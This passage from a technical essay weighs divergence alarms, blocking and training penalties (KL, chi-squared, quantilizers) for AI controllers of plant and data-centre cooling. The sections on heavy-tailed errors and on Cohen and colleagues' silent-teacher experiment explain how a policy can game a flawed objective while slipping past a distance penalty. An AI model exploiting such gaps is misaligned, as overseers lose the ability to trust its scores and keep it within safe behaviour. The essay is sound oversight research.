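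The workload depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and on how long a review takes. If the company makes its 1,000 controller changes over a year, it gets 67 divergence signals, or about 1.3 a week. Reviewing them takes about five hours a week at four hours each, or most of one engineer's year at three working days each. If a more capable AI makes half the sound controllers set off a signal, the total rises to 508. Even at four hours each, reviewing those takes over 2,000 hours, which is more than one engineer can do in a year, and engineers get alarm fatigue just as operators do. The company would then have to raise the threshold, hire more reviewers or accept that some signals will go unread.

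A queue is also easy to neglect because its items don't sound an alarm. Foord describes a power station that tested its emergency trips every year. One failed, and a year later it failed again because nobody had repaired it. The test had detected the fault, but no one was responsible for acting on the result. A divergence queue needs a named owner, a deadline for each item and a consequence for missing it, such as returning the affected controller to its previous version.

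Some flaws may take effect before an engineer reviews them. The valve movement that trips the whole plant, for example, would probably do so within a day. For such cases, operators need ordinary alarms on pressures, levels and missing backups, and the plant needs automatic limits that stop the AI whether or not anyone responds. A divergence signal should interrupt an operator only when it comes with a specific action the operator can take in time.

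## How blocking departures suppresses improvements

A review queue leaves the AI running while an engineer works out what a departure means. An owner who fears an accident may want the alarm to stop the AI instead. This protects the plant if the objective is flawed, but if the objective is sound, it blocks an improvement that the owner may never learn about.

### Four responses, from a log entry to automatic return

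The mildest response to an alarm is a log entry, which records the departure without stopping the AI. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a tool that proposes small changes to a supercomputer's cooling and keeps such a log, with an entry for reviewers at every ten-minute step.

The next step up is later review, in which an engineer must investigate while the AI keeps acting. Under approval before action, the AI waits until a person agrees. Google's early recommendation system worked this way, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The strongest response is automatic return to past practice, in which the old controls take over at once.

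The cost of a false alarm rises along this scale. Suppose that in the invented chilled-water plant, the flagged departure saves €100 a day and the AI's other changes save another €50. A review costs €400 in engineering time, and the result arrives after ten days.

| Response | What the AI does in the meantime | Cost of one false alarm | Cost if nobody reviews it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Everything as before | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
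| Later review | Everything as before | €400 | Almost nothing |
| Approval before action | Everything except the flagged action | €1,400 | €36,500 |
| Automatic return | Nothing | €1,900 | €54,750 |

Stronger responses to the alarm also give more protection. A log entry prevents harm only if someone reads it, and later review leaves a flawed AI running for ten days. The two stronger responses can prevent the harm completely if the alarm goes off before the action takes effect.

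Automatic return to the old rules is already common, though with a different trigger. At the sites Luo and colleagues studied, the old rule program took back control if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. In the heating network Lademann and colleagues describe, the old rules take over when a storage temperature leaves its permitted range, and the AI resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range.

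Resuming automatically makes sense for a temperature limit but not for a divergence alarm. Once the old controls are running, the distance from past practice falls to zero, so the AI would resume, depart again and set off the alarm again. A plant that switched repeatedly between one chiller and two would suffer the wear that its owners were worried about. Requiring an operator to switch the AI back on avoids the cycling, but the plant loses the saving until someone does so.

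Owners could also correct the AI's action instead of rejecting it. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes finding the smallest change to an AI's action that keeps a data centre within its thermal limits. A divergence alarm with a limit of 1°C could change the AI's choice of 9°C water to 8°C, which would keep part of the saving. But no such compromise exists between running one chiller and running two, and the smallest change that satisfies an alarm isn't necessarily safe.

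### Selective labels

When an alarm blocks an action, nobody sees how the action would have turned out. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the bail example from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 paper on the problem. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases them before trial, so no one can tell whether detaining a defendant was necessary. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients.

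Suppose the company with 1,000 changed controllers, 20 of them flawed, blocks every controller that sets off the alarm. The table compares the original alarm with three worse ones.

| Alarm | Flawed controllers blocked | Sound controllers blocked | Flawed controllers that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 49 | 2 |
| Goes off for half the sound controllers | 18 | 490 | 2 |
| Picks half of all controllers at random | 10 | 490 | 10 |
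| Goes off for every controller | 20 | 980 | 0 |

If the harm is visible, the company can see the last column. It also knows how many controllers it blocked in total, but not how many of those were flawed and how many were sound. The first two alarms therefore have the same safety record, although one blocks ten times as many sound controllers. Even the random alarm halves the number of harmful controllers that run, and the alarm that blocks everything has the best record.

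The company can no longer calculate the false-alarm rate. It knows that 931 sound controllers ran, but any number of the 67 it blocked could also have been sound, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6.7%. If it had blocked 508, the rate could be as high as 51%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges instead of single figures in a related setting, where the person who decides which outcomes are observed has information that isn't in the record. The same problem would arise if engineers released some flagged departures and blocked others. They might release the ones they had good private reasons to trust, and the results would then make the blocked ones look safer than they were.

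Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by giving more weight to similar cases with known outcomes, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. An alarm that blocks everything above its threshold leaves no similar cases with known outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest filling in some missing outcomes with experts' judgements where the experts are consistent. That seems less promising for a divergence alarm, because the pilots and plant operators in earlier studies often disagreed about unusual events. If engineers did consistently reject an unfamiliar method, counting their verdict as the outcome would make every alarm about that method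 look correct.

Running the AI without letting it act doesn't solve the problem either. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for liquid-cooling controllers, describes a planned "shadow mode" in which the AI reads live data from a real data centre and software logs its decisions beside those of the existing controller. This would safely show how often the AI would depart and whether it would do anything absurd, but not how the plant would have responded.

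Blocking also deprives the AI of data to learn from. The rule program at Luo and colleagues' sites was so regular that many settings never changed in its records, which made the records a clearly poor guide to the alternatives. Models trained on them often ignored the settings completely and predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although the rule program had produced about ten times as much data. They couldn't test how much this helped.

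Blocked decisions are easier to test in a plant than in a court, because an engineer can try a blocked water temperature next week in similar weather, whereas nobody can go back and release last year's defendant.

### The hot stove effect

Even an owner who tries a departure may reject it too soon. Denrell and March (2001) describe one reason, the hot stove effect, in *Adaptation as information restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so if something went badly by chance, they never gather the experience that would correct their impression. A mistaken good impression is easier to correct, because they keep trying the thing and eventually notice that it disappoints.

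Suppose an AI's new method gains an average of 2 units per weekly trial, but weather and load make the results vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. An owner who blocks any method that shows a loss in its first week will block 31% of methods this good. An owner who recalculates the average every week, and permanently blocks a method as soon as its average drops below zero, will eventually block about 47% of them, most in the first few weeks. Waiting ten weeks and judging once reduces the figure to about 6%. A method that loses an average of 2 units may look good at first, but an owner who checks the average every week is certain to stop it eventually.

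Denrell and March offer this as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. People can behave this way without being timid. A crew that refuses to let the AI run one chiller, for example, may only have tried it in a bad week.

When a divergence alarm blocks departures from historical practice, the owner rejects each new method without trying it. Each alarm may also make people more suspicious of the AI, even if all the alarms were false, because after 50 blocked departures the AI looks like it has tried 50 times to do something dangerous.

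### When blocking pays

The earlier rule for acting on an alarm also covers blocking, with the lost improvement as the cost of a false alarm. If a sound departure gains G units, a flawed one loses L, and a share p of the flagged departures is flawed, blocking all of them pays when

p > G / (G + L)

If a sound departure gains 2 and a flawed one loses 5, blocking flagged departures is better than allowing them only when more than 2 in 7, or about 29%, are flawed. If a flawed one loses 100, the threshold is 2 in 102, or about 2%.

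For the company's first two alarms, which both flag 18 flawed controllers, the net result of blocking everything they flag is, in units:

| | Flawed departure loses 5 | Flawed departure loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 49 false alarms | −8 | +1,702 |
| 490 false alarms | −890 | +820 |

Blocking departures from historical practice is worthwhile when accidents are severe, even if the alarm is almost always wrong. When losses are small, blocking does slight harm with a fairly good alarm and serious harm with a bad one.

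How long gains and losses last can matter as much as their size. An improvement usually keeps producing gains, while an owner can stop a reversible loss after noticing it. Suppose a sound departure gains 2 units a year for ten years, and the owner can reverse a flawed one after it has lost 5. Counting all ten years of gains instead of one raises the break-even share, the proportion of flagged departures that must be flawed for blocking to break even, from 29% to 80%. Few alarms are that precise, so the owner should hardly ever block. If the flawed departure loses 100 before anyone can react, the break-even share is about 17%.

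However, an owner who estimates L from experience can badly underestimate it. Suppose 19 in 20 flawed departures lose 5 units and the other loses 1,000. The average loss is about 55, which puts the break-even share for a one-off gain of 2 at 3.5%. But an owner would need to see about 14 flawed departures to have an even chance of seeing a severe one. Until then, the owner would see only losses of 5 and calculate a break-even share of 29%. At Texas City, 18 start-ups passed without an explosion before the fatal one. For departures that affect pressure, flammable material or the last backup, owners should probably estimate L from possible losses instead of past ones.

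### AI control of data-centre cooling

Blocking departures suppresses improvements only if departures bring gains, and data-centre cooling has some of the best-documented examples. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its recommendations had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. The published evidence was a graph of a typical day of testing, with the recommendations switched on and then off. The site also reached its lowest-ever ratio of total energy to computing energy. A record low is by definition outside the range in the operating log, so a sensitive alarm that compared only outcomes might well have gone off, as might one that compared settings.

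Switching the recommendations on and off is decent evidence that they caused the saving, but the company was reporting on its own product. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later work criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The account of the methods that surprised Google's operators in 2018, such as making colder water in winter, also comes from the company. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google deliberately kept that later system within a narrower operating range for safety and gave up some savings as a result, but they don't say how much.

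*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about a commercial data centre in China. The AI used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from existing records without experimenting on the plant. It set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units in a server room. The previous controllers adjusted each unit separately, and engineers had tuned them by hand to run conservatively and prevent overheating.

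Over 2,000 hours of tests, the AI cut the units' electricity use relative to the servers' by 14% to 21% without breaching the safety limits. In one comparison, the AI ran four units for 14 days and the old controllers ran them for the next 14. The AI used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the air entering the servers below 25°C.

A divergence alarm would very likely have gone off. The old controllers held several fans at almost constant speed for long periods, while the AI adjusted them constantly. The AI generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider, even though its training penalised actions far from those in the log.

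An engineer who investigated would have had good reason to question the size of the saving. The reported figure covers only the air-cooling units, so it leaves out any extra work that wider valve openings may cause for the chillers and pumps elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues call this effect marginal, and their objective includes a penalty for valve opening. The objective has no term for wear on the fans, which now change speed constantly. The largest savings also come from comparing the AI in autumn with the old controllers in May. These problems don't put the overall improvement in doubt, because the 14-day runs were much closer together. Blocking the AI would have lost the saving, while a later review could easily have checked the chillers' meter.

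These successes may not be typical, because companies and researchers have more reason to publish a saving than a failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. The examples show that some departures are valuable, but not what share.

### Move 37 and human Go

The board game Go is a clearer example because everyone agrees on the objective. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone placed on the fifth line from the edge, surprised professional commentators, some of whom first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the probability of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

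That model was in effect a baseline built from logged human games. If AlphaGo was certain to play move 37, the KL divergence on that one move was ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The AI that always ran one chiller on hot, humid afternoons diverged by only 1.9 nats. Almost any threshold would have flagged move 37, and the alarm would have been false, because AlphaGo's objective was to win and that was all its owners wanted.

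AlphaGo won that game, and professionals came to admire the move. But one win is weak evidence that the move was good, because AlphaGo might have won with a more ordinary one. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played several strange moves that were mistakes, and it lost. An alarm would probably have gone off there too, and it would have been useful, although the fault was in how the program evaluated the board, not in its objective.

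*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the moves the program would have chosen. Players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had previously played in the same position became more common, and they were more strongly associated with good decisions than before.

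A baseline built from games before 2016 would have flagged many of these new moves. The program's estimates are good evidence that the moves are sound on the whole, but players had been training with similar programs, so the program may have rated the moves highly partly because they resemble its own. The study also compares periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed to the difference.

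Blocking an AI's departure from past practice can lose more than the direct gain from that departure, because people also learn from what the AI does. Google's operators, for example, adopted new habits from the recommendations they saw. An owner who blocks a method before anyone has seen it work also loses the chance to learn from it.

Departures from past practice are easier to judge in Go than in an industrial plant. A game of Go ends within hours with an undisputed result, and a bad move hurts nobody. A plant can run for years before anyone learns whether a new method has worn out a bearing.

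### Operators and unfamiliar patterns

People may resist a departure even when no alarm flags it. Lademann and colleagues warn that even an AI that performs well may run a plant very differently from the familiar rules, which can make operators less willing to accept it. They add that explaining individual actions may not be enough, since the whole pattern of operation is unfamiliar. They base this judgement on one deployment at a research factory and report no survey of operators. By contrast, Google's operators wanted to know whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

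The results may partly explain the difference. Google's operators had watched energy use fall. In the heating network, the AI's total score over its three days on the real equipment was −297, worse than the −95 for the old rules, so an operator would have had good reason to distrust it. But an owner who gave up after such a short test would never find out whether a version with forecasts of prices and demand did better.

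A divergence alarm could make operators more reluctant to accept unfamiliar patterns, because it presents each one as a suspected fault. Describing the specific departure might help a little. "The AI is running one chiller where operators usually ran two" gives an operator something to check, while "possible flawed objective" encourages them to switch the AI off.

### Letting a random share through

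Engineers can recover the missing outcomes by letting a small, random share of flagged departures go ahead and recording what happens. They would first exclude every departure that could cause serious harm, then release a random sample of the rest. If they chose the sample themselves, they would probably pick the safest-looking departures and learn little about the others.

Suppose 50 of the 67 flagged controllers are low-risk and the company releases 20% of them. If 3 of those 10 turn out to be flawed, the estimated share of flawed controllers is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The alarm that flags 508 controllers might flag 400 low-risk ones, and the company would release 80 of them. If 3 of these are flawed, the estimate is about 4%, with an interval from 1% to 11%. The method therefore works best for an alarm that goes off too often, which is also the kind the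 owner most needs to assess. An alarm that rarely goes off might take years to assess.

If a sound departure gains 2 units, a flawed one loses 5, and 27% of the alarms are real, each release gains about 0.1 units on average, so the owner can learn from releases without an average loss. If a flawed departure loses 100 units, each release loses about 25 units on average, and the owner should look for another way to learn.

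Working systems already experiment within limits. Luo and colleagues had their AI experiment in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, using only actions that it predicted would satisfy the constraints. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports that a system with little prior knowledge learned to regulate a server floor safely after a few hours of moving the controls at random within a safe range. The owners of the Chinese data centre were more cautious and let the AI run 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and then all of them as the results came in.

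Some operators consider even this too risky. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) warns that learning on live equipment could breach service requirements or let a data centre overheat, so the company trains its controller in a simulator. This avoids the danger, but simulated results can be far from real ones, as the heating network shows.

Random release needs firm limits:

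- Ordinary alarms, pressure and temperature limits and the operator's override must stay active throughout.
- The list of low-risk actions should come from a hazard review. An AI whose objective omits wear will rate an action that causes wear as harmless.
- Each release has to be reversible and confined to one unit or site. Releasing the same departure everywhere at once could spread a single flaw across the company.
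- A release must last long enough for the plant to respond. Five minutes of 9°C water reveals very little, and switching back and forth at random would add wear, so days or weeks make better units than single decisions.

The trial results apply only to low-risk departures like those sampled. If 96% of those turn out to be sound, the owner has good reason to relax the alarm for similar ones, but not for departures that remove the last backup or open a relief valve. A departure that slowly ruins a bearing can also look sound in a trial of a few weeks, so engineers should inspect the machines again long after the energy figures look settled.

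## Penalising departures during training

An engineer can discourage departures during training by subtracting a penalty from the AI's score that grows with distance from past practice. The AI then departs only where the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty. Unlike an alarm, which responds to departures the AI has already made, the penalty doesn't need anyone to act on it, but people never see the improvements it rules out.

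### The penalised objective

Training with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − λ D(π, π₀)

Here J(π) is the policy's average score on the stated objective, D is its distance from the baseline π₀, and the weight λ is the price of each unit of distance. If D is the KL divergence between choices of action, the best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

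π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(R(a)/λ)

R(a) is the score of action a. The formula multiplies each action's baseline probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales the results to sum to one.

In the hypothetical chilled-water plant, operators ran one chiller in 15% of the records for hot, humid afternoons. Suppose running one chiller saves 12% of the electricity and each percent saved is worth one point.

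| Weight | Time on one chiller | Average saving | KL from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12% | 1.90 |
| 3 | 91% | 10.9% | 1.42 |
| 6 | 57% | 6.8% | 0.46 |
| 120 | 16% | 2.0% | 0.0007 |
| Operators | 15% | 1.8% | 0 |

With no penalty, the AI always runs one chiller, and with a very large penalty it almost copies the operators. At a penalty weight of 6, its behaviour depends heavily on how much running one chiller saves. If the saving were only 1%, the AI would run one chiller 17% of the time, hardly more often than the operators did, compared with 96% if the saving were 30%.

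The penalty has the same effect whether the objective is sound or flawed. At a weight of 6, the AI runs two chillers 43% of the time. Running the second chiller wastes electricity if one is better, but prevents harm if the owners need a backup that the objective leaves out.

If an action has a baseline probability of zero, any penalty weight above zero keeps it there. If no operator ever sent out water at 9°C, the AI can't either, however much that would save. Under the same penalty, AlphaGo's move 37, which its model of human play rated at 1 in 10,000, would have needed to outscore the alternatives by 9.2 times the weight to be played half the time.

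Choosing between one chiller and two at random would also be a strange way to run real machines. In *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) avoid random policies because such policies need extra safety provisions in live systems. Their method, developed partly at Siemens, penalises combinations of conditions and actions that are unlikely in the log. The penalty is meant to keep the controller where its learned model of the plant is accurate, not to guard against a flawed objective. They decided against penalising distance from the old policy, partly because a controller that has to mimic a policy closely will struggle to beat it.

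### A guarantee for correlated objectives

The owner still has to choose the penalty's weight. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive one from how well the objective tracks the true aim during ordinary operation. An objective is usually reasonable for the behaviour its designer had in mind, which Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, calls the reference policy. In a plant, this would be the operators' normal practice.

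Let r be the correlation between the objective's score and the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If r is above zero, then

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [objective gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy. Under that policy, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the objective's score. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's.

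The proof rescales the true reward and the objective to Z and Z̃, which each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the error, the part of the objective that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the error's average only by spending more time where the error is high. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, limits this rise to at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the objective beyond that must come from rZ, which means the true reward has improved.

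Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 4. The error can then account for at most 1.2 standard deviations of the objective's gain. If the objective gains 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it gains only 1, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25. The objective can never gain more than √χ², which is 2 here, so only gains between 1.2 and 2 guarantee an improvement. If r were 0.3 instead, that range would shrink to between 1.91 and 2.

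An engineer maximises the bound by subtracting √χ², weighted by σ̃√(1 − r²), from the objective, so a better objective needs a smaller penalty. But even a small weight can stop an AI from abandoning a practice that operators almost always followed. Suppose operators kept a spare pump running in all but 1 of 10,000 records, and an AI always turns it off. Then χ² is about 10,000, and even if r is 0.99, the objective would have to gain about 14 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

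The theorem's assumptions are hard to check in a plant. Calculating r requires the true reward, which the owners can't measure, so they would have to guess r. The guarantee also covers only states and actions that the reference policy visited. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves on the reference policy by both measures but the bound never rises above zero. An AI that maximised the bound in that case would just copy the operators, which would avoid a loss but miss the available improvement.

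### Results in four simulated tasks

The experiments used the traffic and epidemic simulations from the Polynomaly benchmark and two other tasks. In one, a controller gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its objective prioritised the cost of insulin over their health. In the other, a language model was trained with a small reward model, while a larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs; higher (less negative) figures are better.

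| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as action penalty |
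| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every controller did much worse than the reference policy. The action penalties prevented this, but in the epidemic and glucose tasks they brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the distribution of actions but moved glucose levels far outside the healthy range, a shift that only the occupancy penalty measures. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because each answer is a single action with no later states.

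Training with the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. An owner who saw only the penalised controller could not tell which case applied.

These results are encouraging, but they are for the best weight the team found for each penalty, and an owner without the true reward couldn't find it this way. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties did work well over a wider range of weights than action penalties. Individual runs can also fail. In traffic, an occupancy penalty that used KL and compared only states had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong. The reference policies were simulated, so the tests don't show how well a penalty based on a patchy plant log would work.

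### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit departures without weighing them against the score. Her *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions in a baseline by the objective and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. It keeps the baseline's proportions within that fraction, so a common action remains more likely than a rare one.

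The guarantee takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Concentrating all the choices in a fraction q of the baseline can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden harm from action a, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

If the operators' practice causes hidden damage averaging €20 a day, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most €200 of damage a day on average. This limit holds even if the owners don't know what the damage is. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm can score higher on the objective.

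Suppose a quantilizer in the chilled-water plant picks whole days of operation to copy, and the operators' daily electricity use follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%.

| Fraction kept | Limit on expected harm | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| All days | Same as operators | 0% |
| Best 10% | 10 times | 5.3% |
| Best 1% | 100 times | 8.0% |
| Best 0.008% | About 12,000 times | 12% |

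To match an AI that saves 12%, the quantilizer would need a limit so loose that it hardly protects anything. The log would also be too short. The best 1% of a year is three or four days, and the last row would require more than 30 years of records to find even one suitable day.

Picking single actions instead of whole days makes better use of the log but weakens the guarantee. If an accident requires three particular decisions in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each decision separately could make the accident 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

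Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the factors missing from the objective can do. Without one, dropping a rare operator habit could lose an unlimited hidden benefit, and only plain imitation of the operators has a guarantee. He tested quantilizers on a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of human play. They beat ordinary optimisers, which exploited the flawed objectives in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, on the hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied, so the theory did not predict well where the method would help.

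### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can get an enormous score while staying very close to the baseline if the scores under the baseline are *heavy-tailed*. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. The policy acts normally almost all the time and occasionally does something that scores extremely high. If that high score comes from an error in the objective, the owners gain nothing from it.

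Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise that chance in either of these ways:

| Scores above | Normal chance | New chance | Rise in average score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The rise in the average is the same, but the KL divergence falls almost to zero. With bell-curve scores, a KL of 0.0003 would limit the gain to about 0.02 standard deviations. A KL penalty can therefore fail completely, and Kwa and colleagues note that measuring KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness. They also find this weakness in an optimiser that picks at random from all actions above a threshold score. A quantilizer works this way, so when errors are heavy-tailed, its chosen actions become no better on average than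 the operators' as q shrinks.

The last column suggests a chi-squared penalty, which stops this exploit if the scores have a finite standard deviation, because the objective can then gain at most √χ² standard deviations. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite standard deviation, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

Heavy tails may also be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that the scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would be over 13 nats from the baseline and gain less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring for these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward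 without limit. But real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so light tails alone don't make a penalty safe.

An electricity meter has a limited range, so a plant that scores its AI only on energy use should mostly avoid the problem. A plant that trades electricity is more exposed, because prices can spike. The engineer could cap the score, but then the AI's score would be the same however far a loss went beyond the cap. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading program.

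### Unreliable baselines in new situations

The penalty measures distance from a model of what operators do, and the model can be wrong. Suppose operators would never open a certain relief valve during normal running, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1% because the log is too short to rule it out. An AI that opens the valve in 0.1% of its decisions, or about twice a week, is at zero distance from the model and receives no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the real operators is infinite.

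Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gets worse in new situations. A careful learner can't be sure what people would do in conditions it has never seen, so it has to leave some probability on things they would never do, especially simple ones, and an AI can exploit that. They prove that once something unprecedented happens, some policy can get almost the highest possible score while keeping its KL divergence from the learned model below a limit. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the objective and the new event. It doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved, and more data raises it extremely slowly.

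The proof assumes an ideal learner that no computer could run, so the team also tried a real language model, Mixtral. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation and earned points when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With KL limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the AI learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which the model predicted more silence and staying silent added very little KL. Another language model judged the original teacher better 89% of the time, and 85% of the time when the limit was 10 nats.

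Adopting a behaviour that the baseline would show once in 22,000 conversations adds roughly 10 nats of KL. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent in this way, so the AI was probably further from human behaviour than the measured distance suggested. The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL limit.

Something similar could happen in a plant. If the baseline predicts that machines will probably keep doing what they did in the last hour, the AI incurs a large penalty for shutting down a pump but almost none for leaving it off. A total divergence of 20 nats over a year of five-minute decisions averages only 0.0002 nats per decision, so an engineer should limit the total as well as the average.

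Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious baseline that considers several plausible models of the operators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. Suppose three models put the chance of running one chiller at 12%, 15% and 20%, and otherwise the operators run two. The baseline uses 12% for one chiller and 80% for two, and the AI asks an operator in the remaining 8% of cases. If one of the models describes the operators correctly, an AI that stays within a KL limit of this baseline also stays within that limit of the operators themselves. The requests for help should become rarer over time. The approach is good in theory, but nobody had a practical way to compute the ideal version, so the team couldn't test it. The requests also bring back some of the human work that the penalty was meant to avoid.

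### Penalty or alarm

A penalty shapes the AI's behaviour before it controls the plant, so it can prevent harm that an alarm would detect too late. It also produces no false alarms, which tired operators may ignore. But an owner can use a penalty only with access to the training, which buyers of a finished controller may not have. An alarm can monitor any controller whose actions are in the plant's records.

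The penalty's main disadvantage is that it leaves no record of what it suppressed. When an alarm blocks 67 controllers, the company knows which ones and can try some later. A penalised AI that runs one chiller 57% of the time looks like a cautious controller with a modest saving. If the log contains a dangerous habit, as it did at Texas City, the penalty also pulls the AI towards that habit without any warning.

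Penalties don't always remove the benefit of using an AI. The AI in the Chinese data centre was trained with one and still made savings. Nobody knows how much more it would have saved, or what would have gone wrong, with a smaller penalty.

Engineers could recover part of the missing record by training the same AI in a simulator with several penalty weights, including zero, and saving the conditions in which the resulting controllers act differently. In the chilled-water plant, the comparison would show that the AI trained without a penalty always ran one chiller, and the saving it predicted from doing so. An engineer could then investigate that change before anyone tried it on the real machines. This method needs a decent simulator and creates another queue of items to review.

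Owners could also put an alarm on a penalised controller. It would probably go off less often, because the penalty removes most departures with small gains in the objective. The remaining departures have the largest gains, which could come from a major improvement or from a serious error in the objective.

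## Finding the cause of a departure

After a divergence alarm, a reviewer has to find out whether the AI departed from past practice because of a better method, a flawed objective, a fault or new circumstances. The easy checks, such as whether the meters work, should come first, because a broken meter would make the rest of the investigation pointless. If the departure could cause serious harm, the operators should return to the old controls before the review begins.

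| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Check the instruments and the process model | A fault, or mere noise |
| Look for changes since the baseline period | An out-of-date baseline |
| Plot each reading's contribution to the distance | Readings that had little to do with it |
| Ask operators why they acted as they did | Nothing for certain, but their answers suggest terms the objective may lack |
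| Add a suspected term and re-optimise | That term as the cause, if only an implausible weight removes the departure |
| Check outcomes the objective doesn't count | Harm that instruments or inspections can already detect |

### Instruments and changed conditions

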